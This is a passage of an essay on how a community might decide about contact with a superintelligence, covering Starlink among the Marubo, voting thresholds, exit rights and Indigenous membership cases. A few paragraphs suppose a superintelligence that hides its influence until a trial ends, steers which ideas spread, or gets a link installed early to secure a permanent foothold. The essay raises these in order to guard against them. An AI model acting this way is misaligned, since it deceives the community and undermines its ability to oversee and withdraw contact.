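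The trap also changes the model of spread. A fixed R assumes that the hundredth person is as easy to reach as the second. But if each new link makes life harder for people without one, R rises as links multiply. A settlement could watch its first ten links for a year, see hardly anyone follow, and still underestimate how fast links would spread after the two-hundredth.

### Satellite internet among the Marubo

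The Marubo are an Indigenous people of about 2,000 who live along the Ituí River in the Brazilian Amazon, and some of them live a week's journey from the nearest town. In September 2023 their villages got fast internet through Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite service. Jack Nicas reported on the result for *The New York Times* in June 2024 (republished by the NZ Herald).

Marubo leaders who wanted the internet asked Enoque Marubo, who had lived in both the forest and the city, how to get it. All Marubo share the surname. He and Flora Dutra, a Brazilian activist, wrote to more than 100 members of Brazil's Congress and got no reply. They then sent a short video to Allyson Reneau, an American speaker and consultant. She bought 20 antennas for about $15,000, using her own money and donations from her children, and came along to deliver them.

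Villagers could call for help immediately after a snake bite instead of relaying a message between villages by radio, and Enoque said this had already saved lives. Teachers shared lessons between villages, and leaders reported environmental damage to the authorities. But people also neglected the work that feeds them. "In the village, if you don't hunt, fish and plant, you don't eat," Enoque said. Leaders responded by limiting the connection to two hours in the morning, five in the evening and all day on Sunday.

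These hours are a collective response to a spillover. A parent who puts down his own phone cannot make his neighbours go fishing, but cutting everyone off at once can. But the hours limit only time, and some of the complaints were about content. One father, worried about the shooting games his sons played, tried to delete them but suspected the boys had hidden others.

Alfredo Marubo, who leads an association of villages that rivals Enoque's, became the strongest critic. The Marubo hand down their history by word of mouth, and he feared they would lose it because people absorbed in their phones no longer talked even to their families. Avoiding the internet himself would not have helped, because he would still have needed others to listen to the stories. He also said young men were sharing explicit videos in group chats. He reported Dutra and Reneau to the federal authorities for entering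 the territory without proper permission. Enoque said Alfredo was not welcome at the tribal meetings.

Tsainama Marubo, who is 73, told Nicas that things had got worse and the young had become lazy, but added, "But please don't take our internet away." Her answer resembles the students' answers about TikTok, though nobody asked her whether she wished the antennas had never come. By April 2024 two more antennas were on their way to the Korubo, a neighbouring people of fewer than 150. The Korubo first had contact with outsiders in 1996, and some remain in isolation. Pulitzer Center's *‘We Want Starlink’* describes their growing use of the internet, solar power and bought food. Nobody yet knows how these changes affect their health and culture.

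News coverage of the connection gave the whole tribe a reputation based on what a few unnamed young men were said to have watched. Nicas had mentioned pornography briefly, but other outlets made it their main story, and TMZ called the tribe addicted to porn in a headline. The *Times* published a second article denying that there had been any hint of such addiction. In May 2025 the tribe, Enoque and Dutra sued the *Times*, TMZ and Yahoo, seeking at least $180 million from each. They said the coverage had portrayed the Marubo as unable to handle the internet, and that Nicas had spent less than 48 hours in the village, although he had written of a week with the tribe. The Independent's *Judge dismisses Indigenous Amazon tribe's lawsuit against the New York Times* (2025) reports that a Los Angeles judge dismissed the claims against the *Times* and TMZ that September. She accepted that some people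 might reasonably find the reporting insensitive, but held that TMZ's segment had contributed to an existing debate, and rejected the claim that the *Times* had called the tribe's youth addicted.

The *Times* article also drew criticism for treating the internet as new to the Marubo. 404 Media's *‘Remote’ Amazonian Tribes Have Been Using the Internet for a Long Time* reports that many families keep a second home in a town, where their children go to school and use the internet. The anthropologist Javier Ruedas, who has known the Marubo since the 1990s, told the site that they had used social networks for years and had planned and worked for decades to bring communications into the forest. He said that in 2009 elders were already worried about outside influences on family life. Enoque wrote that full isolation had ended long ago and that people who want to keep Indigenous peoples away from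 technology ignore their right to decide their own future.

Comparing the Marubo of 2024 with an untouched people gives Starlink too much credit and too much blame. Starlink added constant internet access in the villages, and the hours spent online, the missed fishing and the quarrel should be attributed to that change. The case shows that a few people's initiative can change daily life for 2,000 people within nine months. It is less clear who authorised the change, because leaders asked for the connection but the leader of a rival association objected, and the public accounts do not describe a decision by the Marubo as a whole.

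### Whether a superintelligence could limit the spread

None of these cases involves a superintelligence, and it is unclear whether they overstate or understate how far the effects of contact with one would spread. The program in Brinkmann's experiment was superhuman at only one puzzle. A superintelligence could make discoveries so useful that everyone copied them within a week, which would raise R, or so difficult that nobody could pass them on, which would lower it.

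A superintelligence might also choose its words with their effect on other people in mind. The history of "delve" is a modest precedent. OpenAI's later models stopped favouring the word and used it less than people do, and its use in speech fell too. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers had also begun to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing, so the company's change would not explain the whole decline. Still, the case shows that whoever controls a system can remove a source of influence after somebody notices it. Most influence may go unnoticed, though, since 97% of the people in the picture game failed to notice the chatbot's choice of words.

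A superintelligence could go further by giving only help that people could not pass on. It could treat the nurse's patient with a finished medicine and withhold the recipe, or give advice that works only for one person's body. Dangerous methods would then stay out of the settlement. But the residents would learn nothing they could use without the link, so they would have to go back for every new case and would grow more dependent on it. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people may likewise come to rely on machines for discoveries they cannot learn themselves.

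A superintelligence that is careful about what it says can limit the spread of ideas and dangerous techniques, but this does little to prevent envy and competition. When a patient recovers with its help, his neighbours will see him walking about and want links of their own. Farmers without its advice will still have to compete with farmers who have it, even if the superintelligence never reveals a farming method that others could copy.

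The residents would also have to trust that the system was exercising this restraint. A system that can predict which remarks people will repeat can just as easily choose remarks that spread as ones that don't, and either would look like ordinary helpfulness to the person at the terminal. The settlement could gather some evidence by allowing 20 links for a one-year trial and asking everyone else each month what they had taken up and from whom. If 12 people had picked something up from the 20, and 7 more from those 12, R would be about 0.6. The count would miss changes that nobody noticed, and a superintelligence that wanted wider access could keep its influence small until the trial ended. The settlement would therefore need to keep counting after it allowed more links, and retain the power to close them.

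## How many people must agree

Even a one-year trial of 20 links is contact, so somebody has to approve it before the residents can learn anything from it. If the decision belongs to the 1,000 adult residents, they still have to choose how many votes are enough. Political theorists had mostly considered three answers, which *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae, 1969) sums up as "everyone", "most of us" and "anyone". But a group of 1,000 could require any number of votes from one (the permission rule) to all 1,000 (the veto rule).

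### Weighing one loss against the other

One way to choose is to compare what each side loses when it doesn't get its way. Let c be the cost of unwanted contact to each person who opposes it, and b the cost to each supporter of going without it. If a share s of the residents want contact, opening causes an average loss of (1 − s)c per resident, and staying closed causes an average loss of sb. Opening therefore reduces the total loss only if

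s > c/(b + c)

If unwanted contact is as bad as missing out, contact needs more than 50% of the votes. If unwanted contact is four times as bad, it needs more than 80%. If missing out is four times as bad as unwanted contact, anything over 20% is enough.

Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, derive the same threshold for any group choosing between a change and the status quo. If a project would give each supporter €2 and cost each opponent €5, a group of five should require 5 × 5/(5 + 2) ≈ 3.6 votes, so four in practice. The expected number of opponents doesn't affect the threshold, because the vote itself counts them. If a settlement required 80% only because it expected many residents to dislike contact, it would count their dislike twice.

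People find this hard to get right. In an experiment by the same researchers, participants chose voting rules for 21 sets of possible gains and losses before learning whether they would gain or lose. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, report that fewer than half of the choices were the best available, and that participants favoured the status quo more when losses were more likely, the double counting just described. In the latest version of the paper, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2023) find that the chosen rules captured 63% of the possible gains, more than a fixed simple majority would have, and showed no significant bias towards protecting minorities too much or too little.

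The threshold should vary with the policy. If a supervised terminal bothers its opponents about as much as its absence would bother its supporters, half the votes are enough. Private links might need 80%. A fully open border might bother its opponents nine times as much as its absence would bother its supporters, in which case it would need 90%.

A minority can also win if its members stand to lose more on average. In the vote on the clinic link, which failed by 550 to 450, 100 of the supporters were patients or their carers. Suppose each of those 100 people would lose ten units if the link were refused and each of the other 350 supporters would lose one, an average of three. If each opponent would lose two units from the link opening, the threshold is 2/(3 + 2), or 40%, and the link should go ahead with 45% support. The total loss is 1,100 units if it opens and 1,350 if it doesn't.

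This arithmetic assumes that someone can compare a patient's loss of a possible cure with a neighbour's fear for her children, and add up such losses across people. Nobody has a common scale for measuring them, and residents who expect their answers to set the threshold have a reason to exaggerate. Adding also lets many small losses outweigh one person's death, which a defender of individual rights such as Nozick would reject. The formula still helps reveal disagreements. Someone who insists on 90% is in effect claiming that unwanted contact is nine times as bad as missing out, and the nurse can ask why.

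### Buchanan and Tullock on the cost of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock found a way to choose a rule without comparing different people's losses. They imagine someone choosing a rule for a long series of decisions without knowing which side she will be on each time. She has to compare only her own gains from winning with her own losses from being outvoted, as the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* explains. She could use the same formula, with b and c both standing for losses she might suffer herself.

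Buchanan and Tullock's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two costs that change as a rule requires more people to agree. The cost a resident expects from decisions that go against her falls, reaching zero when everyone must agree, since she can then block anything that would hurt her. The cost of bargaining rises, slowly at first and then steeply. When everyone must agree, each resident can hold out for most of the benefit, because a proposal's backers can't respond to an unreasonable demand by turning to someone else, as they could if they needed only some of the residents. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

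A rule that lets any one person commit everybody works badly. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, any resident of a town can order street repairs, and all property owners share the bill. Each person orders any repair worth more to him than his small share of the cost, so the town spends far too much on its streets. The nurse is in a similar position if she alone can open a channel, because she and her patients get most of the benefit while 1,000 people share the danger. Buchanan and Tullock think even giving one commissioner sole charge of the roads would cost the average taxpayer less.

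Buchanan and Tullock expect a rational person to want different rules for different decisions. If a decision could take away her property or basic rights, she will accept a lot of bargaining to get something close to a veto. Under some zoning laws, for example, changing the permitted use of one plot may require nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree. For routine public business such as fire safety, she will accept a lower threshold. The settlement could likewise require 95% agreement to import a method that might produce a pathogen, and a bare majority to extend the hours of a supervised terminal. Nothing in Buchanan and Tullock's analysis makes half the votes special, and they see little reason to prefer 51% to 49%.

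Payments can make unanimity easier to reach. Homeowners harmed by a factory's smoke could pay for equipment to clean it up, and everyone, including the factory's owners, might then agree to install it. Buchanan and Tullock argue that if a change is a real improvement, the people who gain from it can afford to win over everyone else. But the nurse's patients may not be able to, however much they need the link, because what people can pay also depends on their wealth.

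The theory works best for people who don't yet know where their interests lie. The nurse already knows hers, so she will favour a low threshold, while a neighbour who dreads contact will favour a high one. The settlement would therefore do better to fix the threshold before anyone asks for a link. Even then, it needs a rule for adopting the threshold, and another for adopting that rule. Buchanan and Tullock set this regress aside by assuming that everyone agrees on the constitution. They also admit that their account has little relevance to a society already split into fixed camps, one of which has a clear advantage.

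Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, observes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if the effort of bargaining were all that mattered. Similarly, a superintelligence might offer to work out a compromise for the residents, and they might be tempted to accept because it would spare them months of argument.

### Why a simple majority might be best

Majority rule looks better if the aim is to disappoint people as rarely as possible. A group can disappoint a member by rejecting something she supports or by adopting something she opposes. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves Rae's result that simple majority is the only rule that minimizes a member's chance of being disappointed. The proof assumes that members don't know their future preferences and vote independently of one another.

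In a group of five whose members are each as likely to vote yes as no, a member gets her way 69% of the time under majority rule. If all five must agree, the figure drops to 53%, because she can always block a proposal but can rarely get one passed. Among 1,000 adults, one vote seldom changes the result, so the difference almost disappears, with 51.3% under majority rule and 50% under unanimity. But preferences are rarely so evenly balanced. If 600 of the 1,000 want a supervised terminal, majority rule disappoints 400 people and unanimity disappoints 600.

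The theorem treats both disappointments as equally bad, so its result matches the formula, which gives 50% when b equals c. Rae notes that a conservative would probably give more weight to unwanted change than to unwanted stability, and so should want a higher threshold. The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it was for the unilateralist's curse. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, show that when preferences are correlated, a rule other than majority rule is sometimes better for everybody.

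### Unanimity and the status quo

Requiring everyone to agree to a change favours the status quo. Munger and Vanberg (2021) discuss two complaints about this in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*. One is that the rule treats the options unequally, since opening the settlement takes 1,000 votes but keeping it closed takes only one. The other is that it treats people unequally, because those who prefer the status quo can impose it on everyone else. Any threshold above half has the same bias in a milder form.

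Munger and Vanberg take these complaints seriously but answer that critics need some other standard for judging whether the present arrangement is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any such standard exists apart from people's agreement. A critic can reply that many people never agreed to the present arrangement either. Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that a universal right of consent is impossible. In the settlement, for example, the nurse doesn't consent to the closed policy and her neighbour wouldn't consent to an open one, so no decision has the consent of both.

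The bias also depends on when the settlement adopts its rule. If it adopts unanimity before any link exists, one opponent can keep contact out, but if it does so after the first link opens, one user can keep the link against the wishes of the other 999. A superintelligence that wanted a permanent foothold would only have to get a single link installed before the rule was adopted. The settlement could prevent this by making every permission expire after a year, so that contact needs the same share of votes to continue as to begin.

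Contact is hard to undo, which is a stronger reason to favour staying closed. This increases c and so raises the threshold, but it doesn't justify giving every resident a veto.

### Letting groups rule out what they cannot accept

These rules all apply to yes-or-no questions, but the settlement has five policies to consider. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Chris Dong and colleagues study cases in which each voter ranks several options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. A rule then determines which options have society's consent, which may be all, some or none of them. People choose among the accepted options later.

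The paper gives three reasons for withholding consent from an option. First, too few people may accept it. Second, it may disproportionately harm a minority. Counting approvals would not reveal this, because the count could be the same whether 250 people have mild, scattered objections or all rank the same option near the bottom. Third, a clearly better option may exist. If everyone accepts one policy, it is hard to justify consenting to another that some people reject.

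To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt Hervé Moulin's 1981 proposal that a group should be able to veto a share of the options in proportion to its size. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), when there are only two voters, the surviving options are in the top half of both rankings. If the nurse ranks the five policies from fully open down to closed and a neighbour ranks them in the opposite order, each vetoes two, and only the separate quarter remains.

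The adapted rule is called the Disapproval Veto Core. A group of size S, out of n voters, can block an option if two conditions hold:

- Every member of the group disapproves of the option.
- The share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 − S/n.

Dong and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a game in which voters have equal budgets to spend on blocking options. In the settlement, each resident would get one token, and blocking all five policies would cost 1,000 tokens, or 200 each. A group needs slightly more than the price, and nobody may help block an option she approves of.

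### The veto core and the five policies

Suppose 250 of the 1,000 residents find "fully open" unacceptable and rank it below the other four policies, which make up 80% of the list. Since 80% is greater than 1 − 250/1,000, or 75%, they can exclude it, however popular it is with everyone else. Any bloc of more than 200 residents who rank it last could do the same. If the bloc's members also rank private links second to last, they would need more than 400 people to exclude both policies, because the three policies they all prefer make up only 60% of the list.

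If 250 willing residents, including the nurse, disapprove of "closed" and rank it last, they also exclude that policy. The settlement could then vote among the supervised terminal, the separate quarter and private links. If the other 500 residents find all five policies acceptable, each excluded extreme has 75% approval and would pass an ordinary majority test.

This is probably better for a divided settlement than either extreme, but it doesn't guarantee a good compromise. Private links survive even if a quarter of the residents loathe them, because those residents have used their tokens to block something they like even less. People who want no contact at all have lost the only policy that would ensure it.

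Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets: 319 sets of people's judgements of AI answers to ethical prompts, 600 computer-generated elections, nine elections based on political surveys, 60 elections from a survey about allocating kidneys, and 60 from the Moral Machine, an online survey of dilemmas for self-driving cars. In 50 of the 319 sets of judgements and 37 of the 60 kidney elections, a plain 50% threshold accepted options that a minority should have been able to block. The veto core never accepted such options, but in every political, kidney and Moral Machine election it accepted at least one option that fewer than half the voters approved of. In the median political election, the least popular option it accepted had 4% approval.

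The paper's Approval-Weighted Veto Core fixes that fault by comparing the bloc's size with the number of people who approve of the option, rather than with the whole electorate. If 750 residents approve of "fully open", a bloc of more than 150 that rejects it and ranks it last can exclude it. Any policy that most residents reject fails automatically. In the tests, this rule respected both minorities and majorities, but it often allowed options that some people rejected even when everyone accepted another. Adding a filter based on head-to-head comparisons solved this, and the combination satisfied all three principles on every dataset.

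These tests show that the rules behave as the proofs predict, but they don't show whether the losers would accept the results. The paper also assumes that voters are honest. In the settlement, 201 residents who merely preferred private links could remove "closed" by pretending to find it unacceptable and ranking it last.

### Who writes the list

The number of tokens needed to exclude a policy depends on how many policies there are. If the settlement had ten policies, perhaps because it added versions with different hours or safeguards, excluding one would take half as many.

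| What a bloc wants to exclude | Size needed with five policies | Size needed with ten policies |
|---|---|---|
| Its last choice | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Its two lowest choices | More than 400 | More than 200 |
| Its three lowest choices | More than 600 | More than 300 |

If there were more policies than residents, one person could exclude her last choice, which would bring back part of the veto rule.

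A longer list lets smaller groups exclude a policy, but each exclusion then removes less. Suppose someone replaces "fully open" with six versions that differ only slightly, making ten policies in all. The 250 residents who could have excluded "fully open" can now exclude only two of the six versions, and excluding all six would take more than 600 residents. "Closed" is still a single entry, so just over 100 residents can exclude it.

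Whoever writes the list can therefore strongly influence the result. The superintelligence should have no part in writing it, and neither the nurse nor her fiercest opponent should write it alone. A randomly chosen assembly could write it after hearing from both. The settlement could also count close variants as one policy when calculating how many tokens an exclusion requires, so that excluding all six versions of "fully open" would take 200 tokens in total. Residents would then have to agree on what counts as a close variant, which will be easier before they know how people will vote.

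### Whether closure belongs on the list

Some opponents of contact will say that "closed" should never have been on the list, because staying closed is a right. In their view, other residents can't vote that right away, just as a hospital committee can't remove "no operation" from a patient's choices.

The strength of this objection depends on who holds the right to refuse. A patient's right covers her own body. If each resident has a similar right to refuse contact, that rules out "fully open", because the superintelligence could then approach anyone. It doesn't rule out private links, since a resident can refuse contact by not getting one. An individual right therefore doesn't guarantee a closed settlement. If the right belongs to the settlement as a whole, as it belongs to a people under FPIC, then 201 residents who dislike closure can't give it up on behalf of the other 799. Only the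 settlement can, by whatever share of votes its rules require.

The veto core provides no right of this kind, because it treats all the options alike. Leaving "closed" off the list would not help by itself, because the rule always allows at least one option. Residents who disapproved of every form of contact would still get one.

The settlement could avoid both problems by voting in two stages. Residents would first apply the veto core to the four policies that allow contact, letting any bloc of more than 250 exclude its last choice, and pick one of the remaining policies. They would then vote on whether to adopt that policy or stay closed, using the threshold c/(b + c). If they judged unwanted contact to be four times as bad as missing out, the policy would need more than 800 votes. The nurse could fairly object that this brings back the bias towards the status quo, but residents would have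 openly chosen the size of that bias when they decided how much worse unwanted contact is than missing out.

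## People who want contact and people who refuse it in the same community

Whichever policy wins the vote, the people who voted against it have to live with it. These are residents who want contact, such as the nurse, if the settlement stays closed, and residents who refuse it if the settlement opens. One of those who refuse might be a retired carpenter who likes living where people bring their problems to one another. He can turn down a link, but once his neighbours take their questions to a superintelligence, few of them will come to him.

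### What each of them loses

If the community refuses contact, the nurse loses knowledge she could have used, a farmer loses a better harvest, and a patient may die. The carpenter loses a way of life if the community allows contact, because that way of life can exist only when other people share it.

A resident who refuses contact can lose a way of life he already has, but those who want contact can also lose more than a future benefit. A patient who dies at 40 of a curable illness loses the life she had. What counts as a loss also depends on the starting point, since a child who grew up with a link to the superintelligence would feel deprived if the settlement removed it. Either loss can be permanent. Opening a closed settlement next year won't help patients who have already died, and closing an open one may not bring back the old habits.

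The nurse and the carpenter differ in what it would take to satisfy them. The nurse is asking the settlement to let her deal with the superintelligence. The carpenter may be asking only not to be made to deal with it himself, which the settlement can grant without restricting anyone else. But if he is asking to go on living among people who don't deal with it, the settlement would have to stop the nurse. That second request needs a stronger justification because it restricts other people.

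Otherwise, the losses vary in severity. Curing an illness should matter more than the carpenter's regret about how people talk to one another, but preserving the only community that shares a language or a faith should matter more than a slightly better harvest.

### Whether freedom to leave is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would let the settlement refuse the nurse as long as it lets her leave. As Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) compares a liberal society to a sea and the groups within it to islands that make their own rules, which need not be liberal. The society is liberal because people can form groups and move between them. Most liberals agree that people must be free to associate and to leave, but Kukathas, unusually, thinks this is enough. His view has the advantage that no central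 authority has to judge every group's way of life.

Leaving requires somewhere to go. The nurse can cross the border and find the superintelligence on the other side, but if the carpenter leaves an open settlement, he may find that everywhere else is open too. Even for the nurse, leaving doesn't provide all she wants, because she asked for a link so that she could treat patients who would stay behind.

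The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied to Kukathas and others in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. In many communities girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and learn from childhood that their place is with the family. They may find leaving unthinkable because they would lose everyone they love. People who can't realistically leave also have less influence inside the group, because they can't credibly threaten to go. Okin thought women should not have to choose between fair treatment and their own community.

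Her argument applies well to the settlement, where the sick have the strongest reason to want contact but would find it hardest to leave to get it. A young farmer with savings can walk to the border, but a bedridden patient can't, and a mother may be unable to take her children.

Kukathas accepts that leaving can mean losing a great deal, but he denies that this makes anyone unfree to leave. His view is more convincing for losses the settlement doesn't impose, such as the nurse missing her friends, than for those it does. Confiscating her house would make leaving harder than it has to be. Hutterites are a Christian group that holds its property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada denied a share of a Hutterite colony's assets to men the colony had expelled for joining another church. Any member thinking of leaving such a colony has to consider the prospect of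 starting again with nothing.

Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025), part of the legal code of a tribe in New Mexico, sets strict terms for adults who give up their membership. The Tribal Council questions them to make sure they understand the consequences, then votes on whether to accept. If it accepts, they have 30 days to leave their homes on Pueblo land, and they can never re-enrol or apply to live there again. A member who helps them exercise a member's rights can be fined up to $1,000. These terms don't apply to someone who takes a job elsewhere, and a people with limited land has reason to stop anyone from giving up membership and later reclaiming it. But if the settlement applied them to everyone who crossed the border to talk to the superintelligence, the nurse would have to accept the permanent loss of her home and membership before she had ever talked to it.

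### Protecting a group and restricting its members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka does not think a group may treat its members however it likes just because they can leave. Kukathas (2002) sets out Kymlicka's position in *Multiculturalism as Fairness* before criticising it. A group may claim external protections, which shield it from the larger society's decisions, or internal restrictions, which let it suppress dissent among its own members. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make relations between groups fairer, but reject internal restrictions that limit members' right to question and revise the group's traditions. He values cultures because they give people meaningful options to choose from, so he cannot consistently let a culture forbid its members to choose.

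In the settlement, turning away the superintelligence's envoys is an external protection, and punishing the nurse for arguing for contact is an internal restriction. Refusing her a link is harder to classify because it both restricts her and protects the settlement, which cannot keep the superintelligence out if any resident may invite it in. Kymlicka recognises a similar overlap in the rules that stop members of Indigenous peoples from selling reserve land to outsiders. These rules limit what individuals can do with their land, but he regards that as a by-product of protecting the group.

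The overlap can be handled by looking at the rule's purpose. If the settlement bars a dangerous method to prevent illness, it restricts the nurse only as far as protection requires. If it bars her from asking about child-rearing because the answers might turn people against the council, it is suppressing dissent, even though both rules restrict the same channel.

Kukathas objects that Kymlicka's theory sorts people too rigidly into national minorities, which had a homeland before a larger state absorbed them, and immigrants, who chose to move. He points out that both groups can have voluntary and involuntary members, and he lists children among the involuntary ones. This also counts against his own reliance on the option to leave, because the settlement's founders may have chosen its rules by moving there, but their children never chose those rules and can only leave them.

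### Two women who wanted to belong

Julia Martinez, a member of Santa Clara Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941. Two years earlier, the Pueblo had adopted a rule that granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and still lived there as adults, but they could not vote in tribal elections or inherit her home, and they had no right to stay after her death.

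She and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give everyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge ruled for the Pueblo, reasoning that its people should decide which traditions to keep "because they must live with the decision every day". An appeals court ruled for the Martinez family, partly because the rule was recent and poorly identified who was culturally Santa Claran. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the Act let people go to federal court only to challenge their detention by a tribe, and that Congress had left other complaints to tribal institutions.

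*Revisiting Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (Skenandore, 2002), a comment by a member of the Oneida Tribe of Wisconsin, compares Indian and mainstream feminist views of the case and defends a tribe's right to define its own membership. The Pueblo eventually changed the rule itself. Members voted overwhelmingly for a change (*Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule*, 2012), and the Pueblo repealed the rule in December 2014. Children born since then can join through either parent if the Tribal Council approves. A people can therefore correct an unfair rule without an outside court, but this correction came 75 years after the rule and 36 years after the judgment, which is longer than a patient of the nurse's could wait.

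Sandra Lovelace was born a Maliseet Indian and lived on the Tobique Reserve in Canada until she married a non-Indian in 1970. She then lost her Indian status under the Indian Act, although a man who married a non-Indian kept his. When the marriage ended, she returned to the reserve with her children but had no legal right to stay. By her account, the authorities left her alone only because other members of the community had threatened to defend her by force.

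In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right of people in minorities to enjoy their own culture "in community with the other members of their group". The committee noted that no such community existed outside Lovelace's reserve. It agreed that somebody has to define who may live on a reserve, but held that excluding her was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. Canada amended the Indian Act in 1985.

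The committee was not a court, and it criticised a rule made by Canada's parliament, whereas the Pueblo made its own rule. So the two cases do not conflict, and neither establishes that outsiders may overrule a people's own decision about its members. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have overlooked the state's part in making some members vulnerable within their groups. Lovelace's case is a clear example, because the state wrote the rule that excluded her. Somebody should likewise ask whether the superintelligence helped to trap a dissenter, perhaps by buying up the nearest towns, before accepting its criticism of the settlement's council.

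Martinez and Lovelace wanted a secure place in a community for themselves or their children, whereas the nurse wants to bring something new into hers. The carpenter is more like Martinez and Lovelace in that respect. If his way of life exists only in the settlement, he can't find it by moving. But although Article 27 forbids a state to deny people their culture, it doesn't oblige their neighbours to keep practising it with them.

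### Whether non-interference can shelter domination

The Pueblo won because American law limits outside interference in tribal government. In *Are Indigenous conceptions of sovereignty as non-interference patriarchal?* (Kuokkanen, Lightfoot and colleagues, 2025), four Indigenous scholars debate whether this kind of protection can also shelter powerful people within a community. They start from the feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's argument that insisting on non-interference helps men keep power over women. Rauna Kuokkanen, who is Sámi, points to occasions when calls for a united front silenced Indigenous women who had objected to sex discrimination.

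Gina Starblanket, who is Cree and Saulteaux, gives "a resounding, unqualified yes" to the question of whether claims of sovereignty based on non-interference can perpetuate such patterns today. She doesn't want to abandon the principle, but in her account it once belonged to ways of life in which people were constantly accountable to one another, and it works badly without that accountability. Matthew Wildcat, who is Cree, adds that in the teachings he grew up with, non-interference protected individuals as well as nations, because people should not force one another to act. He also cites research that dates a turning point towards settler rule to when colonial authorities began to punish violence within Indigenous communities. Outsiders can therefore take control of a community by protecting its vulnerable members.

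Kuokkanen concludes that consent has more to do with non-domination than with non-interference. Non-domination means that nobody has undue control over anyone else, so a council that never interferes with the nurse might still dominate her if it could take away her job whenever it liked. The settlement can therefore tell the superintelligence to stay out and still owe the nurse reasons, a hearing and an appeal. If the superintelligence offered to hear the appeal, the residents should refuse and perhaps ask people from another town to hear it.

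The scholars describe individual and collective consent as depending on each other, which fits communities where people talk until they agree. This view is less helpful when the nurse and the council have heard each other out and still disagree. Starblanket says that Indigenous communities did intervene when someone's actions seriously endangered their survival, which suggests where to draw a line. Using a dangerous method could meet that test, but asking for advice about one patient's fever would not.

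### Leaving without the possibility of return

Atxu Marima was about seven or eight when he left the Hi-Merimã, an isolated people in the Brazilian Amazon. Flanagan (2025), in *'Let them live in peace'*, reports that a jaguar had mauled his father, who began to hallucinate that his children were prey. His mother fled with them and decided to seek out settled people. She, his aunt and several of his brothers then died of what he calls flu. The surviving children went to different local families, and his made him work in slave-like conditions until he was about 15.

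Now around 40, he helps Funai protect Hi-Merimã territory from a distance. He won't go back to his people because he fears infecting them. "I know they don't know I exist," he said. He wants others to leave them alone until they choose contact.

A right to leave is worth much less if leaving makes a person dangerous to everyone at home. The rule that keeps Marima away isn't a punishment, and he agrees with it, but he has still lost his language and his people. His mother made the decision in an emergency when he was a child, and like the two girls in the Ecuadorian case, he has lived ever since with a risk he didn't choose. The rule also prevents the Hi-Merimã from learning from him what happened to the family that left.

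The nurse would not bring home an infection, so the settlement would make a serious mistake by keeping her out for good just because she had new opinions.

### How an optional technology becomes necessary

The carpenter could end up needing a link even if the settlement promises that nobody ever has to use one. Suppose the clinic lets patients book through a link but keeps a desk for everyone else. The desk costs $20,000 a year, which is $20 per person while all 1,000 adults use it. When 900 have switched to links, it costs $200 for each remaining user, and when only 20 are left, $1,000. The clinic then closes the desk to save money. Nobody has forced the carpenter to accept a link, but he now needs one to see a nurse.

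The same thing can happen wherever a service has fixed costs. Many people already need a smartphone to park a car or an internet connection to deal with their bank. Beyond booking, the clinic may stop training staff to diagnose without the link, and the school may set homework that assumes pupils have it. After ten years the settlement could reopen the desk in a week, but training a nurse who could work without the link would take much longer.

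Several places have recognised a right to resist this, at least in law. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity that includes a right to an offline life, and the canton of Neuchâtel approved a similar right the following year. Digitalcourage, a German campaign group, wants Germany's constitution to protect access to basic services for people who don't use digital devices.

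Rights to live without AI are narrower so far. European data-protection law lets people refuse some decisions made by a machine alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which was never binding, said people should be able to choose a human alternative to an automated system where appropriate. Both would be more useful to someone who wants a person to decide on a loan than to someone who wants a doctor who has never consulted a machine.

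For a right to refuse contact to work, essential services such as the clinic, the school and the courts would have to stay open to people without links, at the same price and without requiring an explanation. The settlement would have to pay some staff to stay in practice at working unaided, even if those skills looked redundant. Everyone would have to share the cost, or the last refusers would face the $1,000 bill. Employers could not demand a link unless the job required one, and residents with links could not use them to discuss an unwilling neighbour's private affairs.

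Even then, if the clinic's best drug came from the superintelligence, the carpenter could refuse it, but the settlement might have no equally good alternative to offer him. The right would also secure only his first request, for a nurse who works without a link. It couldn't make his neighbours ask him for advice.

### Telephones at the end of the lane

Amish communities weigh each technology before adopting it, and they have tried to limit a technology's effects on everyone while still using it. Around 1910 the Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, forbade telephones in homes, and the dispute contributed to a split in their church. Families still needed to call doctors and vets, and over the following decades their leaders came to accept telephones shared by several households, often in a shed at the end of a lane. Rules vary, and some communities allow more.

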